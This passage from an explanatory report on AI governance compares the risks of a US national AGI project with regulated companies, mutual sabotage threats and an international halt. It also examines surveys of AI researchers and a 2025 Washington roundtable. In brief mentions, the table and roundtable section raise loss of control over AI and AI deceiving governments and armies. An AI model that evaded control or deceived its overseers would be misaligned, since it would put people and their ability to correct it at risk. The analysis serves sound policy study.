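- The AI doesn't provide a decisive strategic advantage, for example because nuclear deterrence still works.
- Political leaders seize power, or are too worried about abuses of power to use the AI at all.

The project would have to avoid all seven to achieve its goal. If it had a 90% chance of avoiding each one, and the chances were independent, it would have only about a 48% chance of success. Not every failure would be a catastrophe. If the methods stopped working, for example, the government would waste a lot of money but might not put anyone in danger.

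The researchers also rate the risks of this project against three alternatives.

| Risk | US national project | Lightly regulated companies | Threats of sabotage between countries | International halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Misuse by criminals or terrorists | Low | High | Low | Low |
| War | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Lasting dictatorship or harmful values | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |

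Comparing the national project with lightly regulated companies comes closest to isolating what the state adds. On these ratings, the state project would greatly reduce misuse, since the government could stop anyone from releasing powerful models to the public. But it would raise the risks of war and dictatorship, and the risk of losing control would stay in the same category. The ratings are the judgements of two people who both favour an international halt, the option they rate safest. They are less sure than Forethought that keeping several companies would spread power more evenly, since AI could make a few companies extremely rich.

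A narrower aim might make a national project safer. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that the project could pursue a particular strategic capability instead of building superintelligence before deciding how to use it. For example, it might use AI workers to gain a large economic advantage without making the AI itself more capable. This would reduce the danger of misalignment, but it might not reduce the Chinese government's alarm, because the project would still seek power over other countries.

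Centralising AGI development could also make it easier to stop. If the government decided that AGI was too dangerous, it would have fewer American developers to shut down. But the project's leaders would have to give up the power they had just acquired, so the researchers want someone to plan for that decision.

### What surveys of researchers asked

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed AI researchers for a study of the field's future and received 475 responses (AAAI, 2025). About 67% of respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth of all respondents were students, and more than half were in North America.

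O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report that 77% of respondents gave priority to "designing AI systems with an acceptable risk-benefit profile", against 23% for "the direct pursuit of AGI". This is weak evidence of opposition to AGI itself, because the two options don't exclude each other. A researcher could want to build AGI and also want its benefits to justify its risks, and few people would choose an option that seemed to leave out acceptable risk.

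The 77% figure may also be based on only part of the sample, because people chose which topics to answer questions about. About 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI. If the share for AGI was similar, between about 150 and 260 people answered. Even with that few people, such a large majority is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The wording of the question is a bigger problem, and so is self-selection, because people with strong views on AGI may have been more likely to answer.

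The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 82% of respondents to the same survey favoured public control of any AGI that private companies develop, but 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place. The question about public control is the closest in any of these surveys to a question about the state's role. But "public control" could mean anything from safety rules to government ownership, and a person could want the state to control a company's AGI without wanting it to build one.

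The Decoder reports that 76% of respondents also considered it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up the approaches used at the time would produce AGI. They answered before GPT-5 or GPT-6 Astra came out, so their views may well have changed. Someone who thinks AGI is decades away may also see less danger in a government that says it wants to build it.

O'Donovan and colleagues ran a much larger survey in June and July 2024. They emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers and analysed responses from 4,260 of them (4.3%). Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. The people in the final analysis may have been unusually interested in AI's effects on society.

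The survey asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. About 11% named malicious use, 4% alignment and control, and 4% the concentration of power. O'Donovan and colleagues take this as a correction to media attention to extreme risks. But the question captures the worry that comes to mind first and doesn't measure how likely people think a catastrophe is. A researcher who thought AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone could still have answered "misinformation" because it seemed more certain.

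O'Donovan and colleagues make the opposite complaint about an earlier survey of 2,778 researchers, which included a question on the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. They argue that asking this treats researchers as able to predict the future and leaves no room for other concerns. Both criticisms are fair, and a good survey would probably include both kinds of question.

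In the same survey, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% in a 2023 survey of the British public. There is more agreement about regulation. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center survey, which included 1,013 AI experts, in which both experts and the public wanted more of it. This suggests support for government supervision of AI, but neither result shows what people think of a government building AGI itself.

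Specialists in AI governance have given more detailed answers about safety practices. For its 2023 *New Survey*, GovAI asked experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 practices for AGI developers. Of 92 people invited, 51 responded, and on average they agreed with each of the 50. 98% agreed that developers should assess risks before release and let outsiders audit their models. These practices overlap with Hastings-Woodhouse's audits and checkpoints, but it was easy for respondents to agree because they weren't asked what to give up for them.

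GovAI told survey respondents that "AGI labs" mainly meant organisations with the stated goal of building AGI, but it also included Microsoft and Meta because they did similar research. The surveyors thought both the work and the declared aim mattered for safety.

It is also hard to decide whose opinion should count. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most hadn't heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and those who had were more worried. The arguments may have made them worry, or they may have learned about them because they were already worried. A survey of all AI researchers therefore includes many people who have never studied the question, while a survey of safety specialists may mostly include people who chose the field because they expected danger.

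A better survey would ask people to estimate the chances of war, loss of control and dictatorship in two futures. In one, the US government runs a single AGI project. In the other, private companies keep building the same systems under government regulation. The answers would still be guesses, but comparing them would show how respondents think state control changes the risks.

### The roundtable in Washington

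In September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists gathered about 80 people at the US Capitol to discuss AGI and national security, including two members of Congress and experts from research institutions, industry and the security field. The organisers could report what people said but not who said it, which may have helped officials speak freely.

Participants found the label "AGI" too vague for policymaking and preferred to define advanced AI by what it can do. One speaker described it as the equivalent of millions of programmers, limited only by computing power. Another stressed its power to deceive governments and armies, and a third its ability to automate AI research. Participants therefore agreed to focus on capability but not on which capabilities matter most, and each definition would lead officials to watch for different dangers.

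They proposed that governments watch for practical thresholds, such as whether a system can automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods or contribute to military decisions. Under this approach, a health ministry's drug-discovery system could need as much scrutiny as a declared AGI project if it passed the same threshold.

Panellists were sceptical of a "Manhattan Project for AI", the kind of programme the US-China commission had proposed in 2024. They argued that a centralised state effort would be infeasible and might backfire, because AI research is largely open, international and private. Their argument about feasibility is weaker than their argument about the consequences, because a government with enough money and legal power could take control of much of the private work, as in Hastings-Woodhouse's scenario.

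Some experts preferred measures that would be useful no matter when AGI arrived, such as crisis exercises, independent testing and a confidential way for companies to report incidents. They also discussed a central office to combine intelligence and planning on advanced AI, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. It would coordinate the government's response but wouldn't direct AI development.

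The participants distinguished conflict over AI, in which states attack or obstruct each other's AI development, from conflict through AI, in which using AI in cyberattacks or military decisions leads to escalation. A declared AGI programme seems more likely to cause conflict over AI, but a government that only buys AI for its armed forces could still cause conflict through it.

The Federation of American Scientists reports broad agreement on several of these points but doesn't give vote counts. The Future of Life Institute helped organise and fund the roundtable, which may have affected who came and what they discussed. The roundtable is therefore better evidence of which arguments persuade people in this circle than of what experts in general believe.
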